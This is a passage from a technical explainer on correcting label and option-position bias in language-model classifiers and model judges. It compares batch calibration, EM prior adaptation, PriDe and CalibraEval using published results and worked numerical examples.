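| 0.99 | 700 | 693 | 7 | Positive | Positive |
| 0.85 | 240 | 204 | 36 | Positive | Negative |
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | 57 | Negative | Negative |

The average probability of Positive is 0.90, which is also the true share of positive reviews. There is no bias to remove, but batch calibration raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The classifier loses 204 correct positives and gains 36 correct negatives, so accuracy falls from 95.4% to 78.6%. The log version raises the threshold to about 0.97 but classifies every review the same way.

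Whether this is a failure depends partly on what the user wants. Accuracy on the negative reviews rises from 57% to 93%, and the average of the two classes' accuracies rises from 78% to 85%. A threshold of 0.9 is right for someone who considers a missed negative review nine times as bad as a missed positive one. Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible would do better with the uncorrected model.

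The losses on PaLM 2 fit this account reasonably well. Somewhat under two thirds of QQP's question pairs are not duplicates, and about two thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs are paraphrases. With an accurate, unbiased model, splits like these would move the threshold to about 0.63 or 0.68, enough to lower accuracy by a few points. But imbalance doesn't always lead to a loss. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are the same, yet batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on BoolQ from 83.99% to 87.83% when the prompt had examples. If the model starts with a large bias, removing it can correct more errors than the imbalance adds.

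Prototypical calibration is less exposed to this problem, because a cluster's centre doesn't depend on how many texts are in it. The fit also gives each cluster a weight reflecting its share of the texts, but Han and colleagues discard these weights. They tested the method with nine mixtures of positive and negative texts on two datasets. GPT-2 XL did best with balanced mixtures, but the method beat contextual calibration even with the most extreme ones.

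A simpler remedy is to put the class frequencies back in, as in the Bayes' rule correction of Saerens and colleagues. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues had already proposed this in July 2023 in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*. They divide each label's probability by its average over real texts, then multiply by the label's expected frequency.

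For the 1,000 reviews, this multiplies Positive by 0.9/0.9 and Negative by 0.1/0.1, so nothing changes. The expected frequencies matter even more for TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types. Descriptions make up 28% of the test questions and abbreviations only 2%. An accurate model's averages would be close to those figures, and dividing by those averages alone would raise the score for "Abbreviation" 14 times as much as the score for "Description".

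Estienne and colleagues tested one version that assumes all labels are equally common and another that takes label frequencies from labelled training data. Both needed only a few dozen unlabelled texts. They point out that users could also estimate the frequencies from what they know about the task. For example, a shop might know roughly what share of its reviews are favourable.

### Estimating the class frequencies

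If the class frequencies are unknown, an average probability of 0.90 for Positive is ambiguous, because the model may lean towards Positive or the reviews may be mostly favourable. Batch calibration assumes that the classes are equally common and treats any departure from equal averages as bias. The EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues instead takes the classifier's old prior, here called π, as known and treats any departure from it as a change in the class frequencies.

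Suppose π is 0.5 for each label and the batch average is 0.8 for Positive. After one round, the estimated frequencies are 0.8 for Positive and 0.2 for Negative, which multiplies every review's odds of Positive by four. A review with a 40% probability of Positive rises to 73%. Batch calibration instead uses the same average to divide the odds by four, which lowers the review's probability from 40% to 14%.

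EM has a good record with trained classifiers. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes it as performing extremely well at estimating class frequencies, whereas simply counting the classifier's answers gives biased estimates when the frequencies change. For example, if a classifier is right 90% of the time on each class and only 10% of the texts are positive, it will label 18% of the texts positive, half of those wrongly.

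But EM relies on the classifier's probabilities, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that these must be reasonably accurate on the new texts. The original paper stated this assumption, but later work has rarely mentioned it. A language model with a strong label bias may not satisfy it. The prior π must also be estimated.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) estimates label bias without using the user's texts. The model continues the prompt with 100 new inputs, and the method averages its label probabilities over them. If 90% of a user's reviews are positive, that imbalance doesn't affect the estimate. However, the generated texts may not resemble real ones. When Han and colleagues compared generated and real texts for their own method, real texts worked slightly better.

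The same paper gives some of the best early evidence that the bias is mostly a shift. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL ranked a random positive film review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time for most prompts, but its average macro-F1 barely reached 0.8. Correcting the prior raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points across 12 models.

This correction still sets the new frequencies equal, which the paper calls its main limitation. The paper also reports attempts to estimate these frequencies with EM, but the estimates were so unstable that the corrected model often performed worse than the uncorrected one, especially on datasets with many labels.

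Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem had more success in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026), though the gains were small. They tested models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option without generating text. They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. For π they used the model's average prediction over a set of development texts, which they call the implicit prior. They then resampled each of five labelled test sets to produce 50 different class mixtures.

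EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, but had no statistically clear effect on the other three datasets. Labelled data helped far more. On hate speech, Jev's average error under these changed mixtures was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 with EM alone, and 0.071 when Iqbal and colleagues first recalibrated the model on labelled texts and then ran EM.

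Setting π to the true class frequencies increased the error. On financial sentiment, the error was 0.107 without a correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true one. EM needs the prior that the model's own probabilities reflect, and Jev's probabilities are biased. Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41.0% on development texts, although 59.5% of them were neutral. If π is 59.5%, EM treats the lower average as a drop in the share of neutral texts and lowers the neutral class's probability even further.

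Contextual calibration did even worse, lowering macro-F1 on the same two datasets by 7.6 to 27.0 points for every model that had no training on the task. Jev's interface also rounds probabilities to two decimals and often returns exact zeros, so the calibration weights for its labels differed by as much as a factor of a million.

However, EM with the implicit prior doesn't remove label bias. If the class frequencies haven't changed, the batch average is close to π and EM barely changes the probabilities. In the study's control samples, which kept the original mixture, EM raised Jev's error by 0.1 and 0.4 points on the same two datasets. The test was also easier than real use because the resampling changed only the class frequencies. After a bank's service outage, for example, complaints become more frequent, but customers also complain about different things, which EM can't correct for.

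## Option letters and positions in multiple-choice questions and model judges

Option letters, unlike labels such as "Positive", let a user distinguish a biased model from an uneven mix of right answers without labelled data. In a multiple-choice question, "A" stands for whichever option comes first, so the user can rearrange the options until each has appeared under every letter. If the model still prefers "A" across these orderings, the preference can't come from what the options say. The same test works on model judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one.

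### How much the letter matters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Llama-30B got 53.1% of the MMLU questions right with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D.

The model may prefer an option's letter or its place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had the model give the option's text. They measured bias with RStd, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across questions grouped by the letter of the right answer. RStd is in percentage points and, unlike Reif and Schwartz's RSD, isn't divided by overall accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, removing the letters lowered RStd from 5.5 to 1.0, so most of its bias seems to come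 from the letters. But for Llama-2-13B, RStd rose from 7.5 to 9.6. With the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the answer texts, which is a different task, so the change in RStd can't be attributed to the letters alone.

### PriDe

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, assumes that a letter's probability is a product of two parts:

P(letter | question, order) ∝ prior(letter | question) × belief(option under that letter | question)

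The belief is how likely the model rates an option based on its content, and it must not change when the options are reordered. The prior is the effect that a letter and its place in the list have on the model's choice, which must be the same whichever option appears there.

1. Pick a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation of its options (ABCD, BCDA and so on).
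2. For each of these questions, average the log probability of each letter over the rotations. Every option has appeared once under every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average, and any remaining difference is due to the prior.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that sum to one, then average them over the questions to get one shared prior.
4. Ask the remaining questions once and divide each letter's probability by its shared prior.

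This procedure needs no labels, and unlike batch calibration it doesn't assume that the right answers are spread evenly over the letters.

Take an invented question with two options, where the model favours the right option by 2 to 1 and the letter A by 3 to 1:

| Right option at | Odds of A over B | Answer | Odds after dividing by 3 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | A (right) | 2 | A (right) |
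| B | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | A (wrong) | 0.5 | B (right) |

We can recover the prior from the odds of 6 and 1.5 alone by taking their geometric mean, √(6 × 1.5) = 3. In log-odds, the letter adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to A in both orders.

With two options, this calculation fits any pair of odds exactly, so a single question can't show whether the factorisation is true. Using the prior on other questions is risky. Suppose the model gives A 70% on a new question, or odds of 2.33. Dividing by the prior odds of 3 gives 0.78, which changes the answer to B. If the bias towards A on this question is only 1.5 to 1, the corrected odds should be 1.56 and the answer should stay A.

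These are the average changes over the 20 models on ARC Challenge, without in-context examples:

| Share of questions asked in all four orders | Cost | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15× | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| 40% | 2.2× | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| 80% | 3.4× | −8.5 | +4.9 |
| 100% (plain averaging, no shared prior) | 4× | −8.6 | +5.7 |

At 5%, PriDe achieves about two thirds of the reduction in RStd that averaging does, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Averaging also combines four attempts at the question, which may help for reasons unrelated to the option letters.

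The prior transferred reasonably well between subjects, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe made some models worse. On ARC Challenge, it raised the RStd of Llama-2-70B, the most accurate open model in the test, from only 2.3 to 5.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned no probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them by sampling 100 answers per prompt.

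### CalibraEval for model judges

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, argue that multiplication is too simple a model of how bias and judgement combine. Their method learns a curve that converts the judge's probability for "A" into a corrected one. For each pair of answers in an estimation set, it uses three versions of the prompt:

- s₀ is the probability of "A" in the original prompt.
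- s₁ is the probability of "A" when the answers trade places and keep their letters.
- s₂ is the probability of "A" when the answers trade places and the letters stay put, so that "A" now means the other answer.

For an unbiased judge, s₀ equals s₁, and s₀ and s₂ sum to one. The method looks for a curve g that makes this as nearly true as possible, by minimising the following sum over all the pairs:

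[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

Without the last term, a curve that returned 0.5 for everything would be perfect. The curve must also never fall as the original probability rises.

If the curve never falls, the judge picks "A" above a single threshold, whatever the curve's shape. PriDe also sets one threshold, which is 75% in the example above. So with two answers, the methods can reach different verdicts only if they put the threshold in different places. Otherwise, the curve's extra flexibility changes only the reported confidence.

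Li and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of paired answers. The table gives average kappa, a measure of how well the verdicts agree after swaps, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
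| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration made all six judges less consistent, and domain-context calibration had the same effect on three of them. A judge's bias when comparing two copies of "N/A", or two strings of random words, is apparently a poor predictor of its bias when comparing real answers. CalibraEval did best throughout, but it barely helped GPT-4o and left the small judges very inconsistent.

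The gains in accuracy were modest. On RewardBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 65.3% to 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval. The comparison omits an obvious alternative, asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the results. CalibraEval took more runs than this would in the main test, because it learned its curve from three versions of every pair. However, learning the curve from a tenth of the pairs reportedly gave GPT-3.5 Turbo most of the benefit, and the curve can then be reused.

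### Is the preference the same for every question?

Models change their answers mostly when the options are close. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) ran 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and asked each question in every rotation of its options. They count a question as flipping if the chosen option, rather than its letter, changes between rotations. Within a typical model and benchmark, a flipping question had a smaller gap between its two leading options than a stable one about 85% of the time. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) reports that model judges comparing scientific papers gave more consistent verdicts when the papers' review scores were further apart, though the effect was weak.

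Even a constant preference for one letter affects hard choices more than easy ones, because a swap changes the answer only when the evidence for the better option is weaker than the preference. If the letter always adds 1.10 to the log-odds of A, swapping the two options changes which one the model picks when the evidence for the better option is 0.69, but not when it is 2.0. More changed answers on hard questions therefore don't show that the preference grows with difficulty.

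The same caution applies to recent tests of judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with built-in reasoning switched off. Among the 16 tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped positions was 9% on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts about 40% less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that some newer models judge hard items more consistently, but JudgeBench wasn't hard for these two models, which agreed with its labels about 96% of the time, compared with 85% on MT-Bench.

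A better test is to remove the shared preference and see whether the flips stop. If the preference were constant and PriDe measured it correctly, the answers would agree in every order. Ok and colleagues tried this, and also tried combining each order with its reverse by multiplying each option's two probabilities. These are the results for questions with at least three options:

| Method | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Accuracy range across letters | Change in accuracy |
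|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Order combined with its reverse | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points |

The accuracy range is the difference in accuracy between putting every right answer under the best letter and putting every one under the worst. PriDe narrows this range almost as much as combining the option orders does. It spreads the changing answers more evenly across the letters, but it doesn't make the answers much more stable, because nearly as many questions start flipping as stop.

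This is strong evidence against one constant preference, but Ok and colleagues don't separate errors in the estimated prior from preferences that differ between questions. A small estimation sample probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a version of batch calibration that averaged over all the test questions gave a similar pattern. Preferences that differ by question would easily explain the result. If half the questions pull the model towards A by 3 to 1 and the other half towards B by 3 to 1, the shared prior is even, and dividing by it changes nothing.

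Some judges lean in different directions on different items. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries to test for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in only one, so a single offset describes the direction of its bias well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second summary regardless of content in 68 comparisons and the first in 38. Its estimated overall bias was close to zero, and an offset that small can't correct either group.

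The preference also changes with the task. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the share of Haiku 4.5's verdicts favouring the first answer was only 4 points from half. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Both the prompts and the texts differed between these studies, but whatever caused the reversal, a prior measured on one task could push a judge in the wrong direction on another.

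None of this shows that the preference itself grows with difficulty. To find out, one could compute each question's prior from its two orders, as in the example with odds of 6 and 1.5, and check whether it gets larger as the evidence gets weaker. Flip counts can't test this because they depend on both the preference and the strength of the evidence.

### How large the bias is now

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that most model judges favoured the first answer, sometimes heavily. The bias now varies widely between models. In Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, the first answer's share of the verdicts was within half a point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but differed from 50% by 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A share near 50% can still result from opposing biases that cancel out, as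 with DeepSeek.

Some of what looks like sensitivity to order is randomness. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models 535 MMLU questions in four orders, and also repeated one order:

| Model | Changed in any of four orders | Changed between two orders | Changed when the same order was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |

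Only for GPT-6 Luna did a new order change clearly more answers than asking again.

### What averaging over orders costs and achieves

Averaging over option orders can remove a preference that differs from question to question, which correcting with a shared prior cannot do. In the two-option example, the right option has odds of 6 in one order and 2/3 in the other. Their product is 4, the square of the 2-to-1 odds the model would give without letter bias. The bias cancels whatever its size on that question.

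For a judge comparing two answers, using both orders only doubles the computation. Four options have 24 possible orders, so evaluators usually use only the four rotations or one order and its reverse. Reversing takes just two runs, but it doesn't remove all position bias because each option appears only at A and D or only at B and C. A steady decline in preference from A to D cancels, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed to use every order by storing the model's computations for the question, which is the same each time.

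The benefits are limited. In Ok and colleagues' experiments, averaging over an order of the options and its reverse reduced the share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order from 15.4% to 10.6%, while PriDe left it unchanged. But on about 39% of the questions where the answer stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong one. Averaging makes the model choose one option, which may well be wrong if the model doesn't know the answer.

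The method also works best with probabilities. A judge that returns only "A" in both orders has picked each answer once, so the user has to treat the result as a tie. If the judge instead gives "A" a probability of 86% in the first order and 60% in the second, the two verdicts together favour the answer that was "A" in the first order.

Permuting the options can't remove a preference based on an option's content. A famous name is just as famous under D as under A, so its popularity still raises its score after averaging over orders. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on questions with popular but wrong options. In one version of the test, when models answered incorrectly despite knowing the answer, they chose an option more popular than the right one 99.8% of the time.

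## What one weight per label can and cannot correct

Most of the corrections described so far multiply each label's probability by one fixed weight, which they compute from an estimate of the label prior. They differ in how they make that estimate. With two labels, the weights move the threshold between them, and the right weights remove a label offset completely. But they can't change the order in which the model ranks the texts, so if a cue in some texts biases the model strongly enough, it causes errors that no weight can fix.

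### The methods side by side

| Method | Where the prior comes from | Data needed | Main assumption | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Dummy inputs such as "N/A" | None beyond the prompt | Real texts have the same offset as the dummy | QNLI accuracy for PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9% |
| Domain-conditional PMI | A short string such as "the answer is:" | None | Every option is equally likely before one reads the question | On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 53.5%, against 77.2% with the per-token average |
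| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | About 50 unlabelled texts | The random words favour no label | On TweetEval-hate, three newer models gave every tweet the same label |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The in-context examples, each run as the input | Labelled examples, preferably eight or more | A few examples represent the task's texts | Considerable bias remained on some tasks |
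| Batch calibration | The average over real texts | About ten unlabelled texts | The classes are equally common | QQP accuracy for PaLM 2-L fell from 82.6% to 79.6% |
| PriDe | Questions asked with their options rotated | A small share of the questions, without labels | The preference for a letter is the same for every question | Nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped |

A similar comparison in *Batch Calibration* also marks prototypical calibration as unreliable when there are many classes.

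### One constant per label

In log space, dividing by the prior becomes a subtraction:

log corrected score(y) = log P(y | text) − log prior(y)

The last term is the same for every text. With two labels, only the difference between their two constants matters, so the rule is

answer Positive if log-odds(text) > c, where c = log [ prior(Positive) / prior(Negative) ]

Guo and Yuan use this form to compare the methods, which then differ only in the number they choose for c.

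Some methods with different names therefore give the same answers. *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential* (2023) describes "calibration by marginalization", which uses the sum of a label's probabilities over all the test texts as its prior. That sum is the batch average times the number of texts, which is the same for every label, so dividing by either picks the same labels. Guo and Yuan also tested a method that takes c from an empty prompt instead of "N/A", and it repaired the same 16 lopsided combinations of model and label words as contextual calibration.

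The constant can be very large if the estimated prior is close to zero. When Wang and colleagues applied contextual calibration, they prevented division by zero by raising any prior below one in ten billion to that value. But a label at that floor still gains about 23 units of log-odds, far more than the evidence in most texts contributes.

A few methods don't fit this form. PMI on open-ended questions has a separate constant for each answer, so the questions share no threshold. Prototypical calibration draws a curved boundary, which can cut the range of scores in more than one place. Normalised contextual calibration divides each label's log probability by its number of tokens, so when the labels have different lengths, it stretches the scores as well as shifting them. Guo and Yuan tried this method on 15 lopsided combinations, and it repaired none of them.

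Even a pure offset is constant only for one prompt. Some systems pick new in-context examples for each text, usually ones that resemble it, so the offset changes from text to text. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a fixed prior misses this variation, while measuring a new prior for every text can take too much computation.

### Dividing and subtracting the prior

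With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, subtracting the prior gives the same answers as dividing by it, as it did for contextual calibration. To see why, write p₁ for the probability of label 1 and p̂₁ for its estimated prior, so that label 0 has 1 − p₁ and 1 − p̂₁. Dividing picks label 1 if

p₁ / p̂₁ > (1 − p₁) / (1 − p̂₁)

Multiplying out gives p₁ − p₁p̂₁ > p̂₁ − p₁p̂₁, which simplifies to p₁ > p̂₁. Subtracting picks label 1 if

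p₁ − p̂₁ > (1 − p₁) − (1 − p̂₁)

The right-hand side equals −(p₁ − p̂₁), so this also simplifies to p₁ > p̂₁.

*Batch Calibration* nevertheless describes dividing as a "rotation" of the decision boundary and subtracting as a "shift". Both descriptions are right for a graph with one label's probability on each axis. Without a correction, the boundary is the diagonal p₀ = p₁. Dividing by the prior turns this line around the origin, and subtracting the prior slides it sideways:

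- Dividing: p₀ = (p̂₀ / p̂₁) × p₁
- Subtracting: p₀ = p₁ + (p̂₀ − p̂₁)

Both new lines pass through the prior, (p̂₁, p̂₀). If the two probabilities always sum to one, every text lies on a single straight segment that both lines cross at the prior, so the boundaries differ only where there are no texts.

Dividing by the priors and subtracting them can give different answers if the user doesn't rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the raw priors are 0.3 for Positive and 0.1 for Negative, and a review gets 0.5 and 0.2, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing gives 1.67 for Positive and 2 for Negative, so the answer is Negative. Subtracting gives 0.2 and 0.1, so the answer is Positive. After rescaling, Positive has a prior of 0.75 and a probability of 0.71 for this review, so both methods answer Negative.

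Dividing a label's probability by its prior shifts the log probability, because it subtracts the log of the prior. *Batch Calibration* subtracts average log probabilities in its experiments, so what it calls a shift is the same as dividing the probabilities.

With three labels, the rescaled probabilities fill a triangle instead of a segment. The decision boundaries for dividing and subtracting still meet at the prior, but they extend from it in different directions. The two methods can therefore choose different labels for the same text, as in the earlier example with content-free probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With three or more labels, only dividing adds a fixed constant to each label's log score.

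### The correction each text needs

How far can a constant get? Gundem and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write down the correction that would turn a model's log-odds into the true ones. For two labels it is

true log-odds(x) = model log-odds(x) + class-conditional term(x) + label-marginal term

The two terms are:

- Label-marginal: log [ P(Positive) / P(Negative) ] − log [ P_model(Positive) / P_model(Negative) ]
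- Class-conditional: log [ P(x | Positive) / P(x | Negative) ] − log [ P_model(x | Positive) / P_model(x | Negative) ]

The label-marginal term compares the true class frequencies with the model's prior, so it is the same for every text. The class-conditional term compares how strongly the text x really favours one class with how strongly the model treats it as favouring that class, so it can vary from text to text.

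The invented review "Spielberg on autopilot" has evidence of −0.9, an offset of +0.48 and +0.6 from the name. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the model judges the rest of the review correctly, and Spielberg's name appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The label-marginal term is then −0.48. The class-conditional term is −0.6, because the model treats the name as 1.8 times as likely in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one, when it is equally likely in both. This review needs a total correction of −1.08, while a review that doesn't mention Spielberg needs only −0.48.

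No single constant can supply both corrections. If half the reviews mention Spielberg, averaging the two needed corrections gives −0.78, which under-corrects reviews with the name by 0.30 and over-corrects the others by the same amount.

Methods that use one weight per label assume that the needed correction is proportional to one divided by the model's prior, as Gundem and colleagues formalize it. This sets the class-conditional term to zero and treats the classes as equally common. Estienne and colleagues put known class frequencies back in, which relaxes only the second assumption and still gives each label a single constant.

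Saerens and colleagues stated the same condition for their formula in 2002. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows what happens when that condition fails. The paper is about a different decision, whether to trust a document that contradicts what a model already knows, and its prior is the share of documents that are right. On the GRACE dataset, where that share is one in four, using the true share as the prior gave an expected calibration error of only 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.054 for a Llama model. On ClashEval, the true share again gave the lowest error of any prior tried, but the error was still high because more than the frequencies had changed.

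### The ranking stays the same

Subtracting c from every text's log-odds leaves the difference between any two texts unchanged:

[ log-odds(x) − c ] − [ log-odds(x′) − c ] = log-odds(x) − log-odds(x′)

The correction therefore keeps the texts in the same order, from most negative to most positive, and only moves the cutoff between the two labels. If a negative review scores higher than a positive one, every cutoff misclassifies at least one of them. With more than two labels, the same holds for each pair of labels.

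*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) proves the equivalent result for confidence scores and treats it as an advantage. If new questions are slightly harder overall, but the model still ranks easy ones above hard ones, a single shift can correct the average confidence without changing that useful ranking. Similarly, correcting the prior worked well for GPT-2 XL on film reviews because the model already ranked them nearly correctly.

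Moving the threshold helps little when the scores rank inputs in the wrong order. Gundem and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time because its ranking is mostly backwards. The best threshold raises accuracy to 50%, while a correction that can also reverse the order raises it to 80%.

Guo and Yuan found that balancing how often a model gives each label did not always restore its accuracy. On three additional pairs of label words, 298 combinations of model, label pair and prompt produced lopsided answers. Subtracting the average log-odds evened out the answers in all 298 but restored accuracy in only 207. In the other 91, the model gave each label about equally often but was still often wrong.

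When a constant correction lowers accuracy, the problem is a poor estimate of the constant rather than the use of a constant, because a constant of zero would have left the scores unchanged and avoided the loss. This applies to the losses in the table above for methods with one weight per label.

Gundem and colleagues used Llama-2 to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. With eight examples in the prompt, its macro-F1 fell from 68.7 without a correction to 33.6 with contextual calibration, 33.3 with domain-context calibration and 33.6 with batch calibration. Mistral's score fell from 61.8 to about 33 with each method. It isn't clear why three different ways of estimating the constants lowered the scores by nearly the same amount. Better constants did exist, because making no correction is the same as using an equal constant for every label. Across their datasets, Gundem and colleagues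 got better results than these three methods by learning the constants from labelled examples.

### An example with four groups

A small invented example shows what a cue does to these corrections. Half the texts are positive, with evidence of +1, and half are negative, with evidence of −1. The prompt adds an offset of +0.5 to all of them. Half the texts in each class also contain a cue that adds +2.4, which gives four groups of equal size:

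| Group | Evidence | Offset | Cue | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no cue | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Negative, no cue | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Positive, cue | +1 | +0.5 | +2.4 | 3.9 |
| Negative, cue | −1 | +0.5 | +2.4 | 1.9 |

These are the answers with different corrections:

| Correction | Threshold | Positive, no cue | Negative, no cue | Positive, cue | Negative, cue | Accuracy |
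|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Subtract the exact offset | 0.5 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Batch average of the probabilities | 1.16 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Batch average of the log-odds | 1.7 | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% |
| Subtract the offset and the cue from every text | 2.9 | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
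| Subtract 2.4 only where the cue occurs | 0 | right | right | right | right | 100% |

Measuring the offset perfectly doesn't help, because the offset of 0.5 wasn't causing any errors. The average log-odds over the batch is 1.7, which lies between the log-odds of the positive texts without the cue and those of the negative texts with it. Those two groups are in the wrong order, so a threshold between them misclassifies both.

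No single threshold classifies more than 75% of the texts correctly. From lowest to highest, the groups are negative, positive, negative and positive, so one threshold can't separate the negative texts from the positive ones. Raising it to 2.9 corrects the errors on negative texts with the cue but causes errors on positive texts without it.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result here from averaging log-odds. As probabilities, the four scores are 82%, 38%, 98% and 87%, which average 76%. That corresponds to log-odds of 1.16, less than the 1.7 from averaging the log-odds directly, because a probability can't exceed 100% however high the log-odds go. Published tests of batch calibration also differ in which average they use, and Gundem and colleagues average the probabilities.

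Neither average is always better. If the cue adds only 1.6, the log-odds are 1.5 for positive texts and −0.5 for negative texts without the cue, and 3.1 and 1.1 with it. Every positive text scores higher than every negative one, and a threshold at the average log-odds, 1.3, classifies them all correctly. Using the average probability puts the log-odds threshold at 0.97, which leaves accuracy at 75%. Subtracting the exact offset of 0.5 gives the same accuracy.

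So a constant can sometimes make up for a bias that isn't constant. In this example, it can as long as the cue adds less than 2, the gap between the positive and negative evidence. This may explain GPT-J's gains on hateful tweets.

Above that limit, the correction has to differ between texts. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found that changing one gender word in a patient's notes altered up to 53.5% of a model's answers about diseases for which gender was irrelevant. When they applied their correction to every document instead of selected ones, the share of correct positive diagnoses that became incorrect rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

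But a correction that varies with the text isn't necessarily a good one. Guo and Yuan tried subtracting the log-odds the model gave the same text without in-context examples. This repaired 4 of their 45 lopsided combinations and damaged 5 of the 41 healthy ones, whereas contextual calibration repaired 16 and damaged 2. One likely reason is that a model can partly judge a review without examples, so subtracting that judgement removes evidence along with the bias.

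### What average accuracy hides

In the four-group example, an accuracy of 75% is low enough to make a user suspicious. If the cue appeared in only 10% of the texts, the uncorrected model would be right 95% of the time but would still misclassify every negative text with the cue. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a small group hardly affects it.

Worst-group accuracy is a common measure that avoids this. One divides the labelled test texts into groups by true label and by whether the cue is present, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of misleading correlations in machine learning, writes each group as g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the cue:

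worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of accuracy(g)

It is zero for every single threshold in the example above, because each one gets at least one whole group wrong.

Real scores are less tidy, so suppose that the log-odds in each group vary around the values in the example, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the cue again in half the texts, the accuracies are approximately:

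| Correction | Positive, no cue | Negative, no cue | Positive, cue | Negative, cue | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 69% | 100% | 3% | 66% | 3% |
| Subtract the exact offset | 84% | 84% | 100% | 8% | 69% | 8% |
| Subtract the average log-odds | 42% | 99% | 99% | 42% | 70% | 42% |
| Subtract the offset, and the cue where it occurs | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

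Subtracting the average log-odds no longer looks like the worst option. Compared with subtracting the offset, it raises average accuracy by only about one point but worst-group accuracy by 34 points. However, it lowers accuracy on positive texts without the cue from 84% to 42%. No single threshold raises the average much above 70%.

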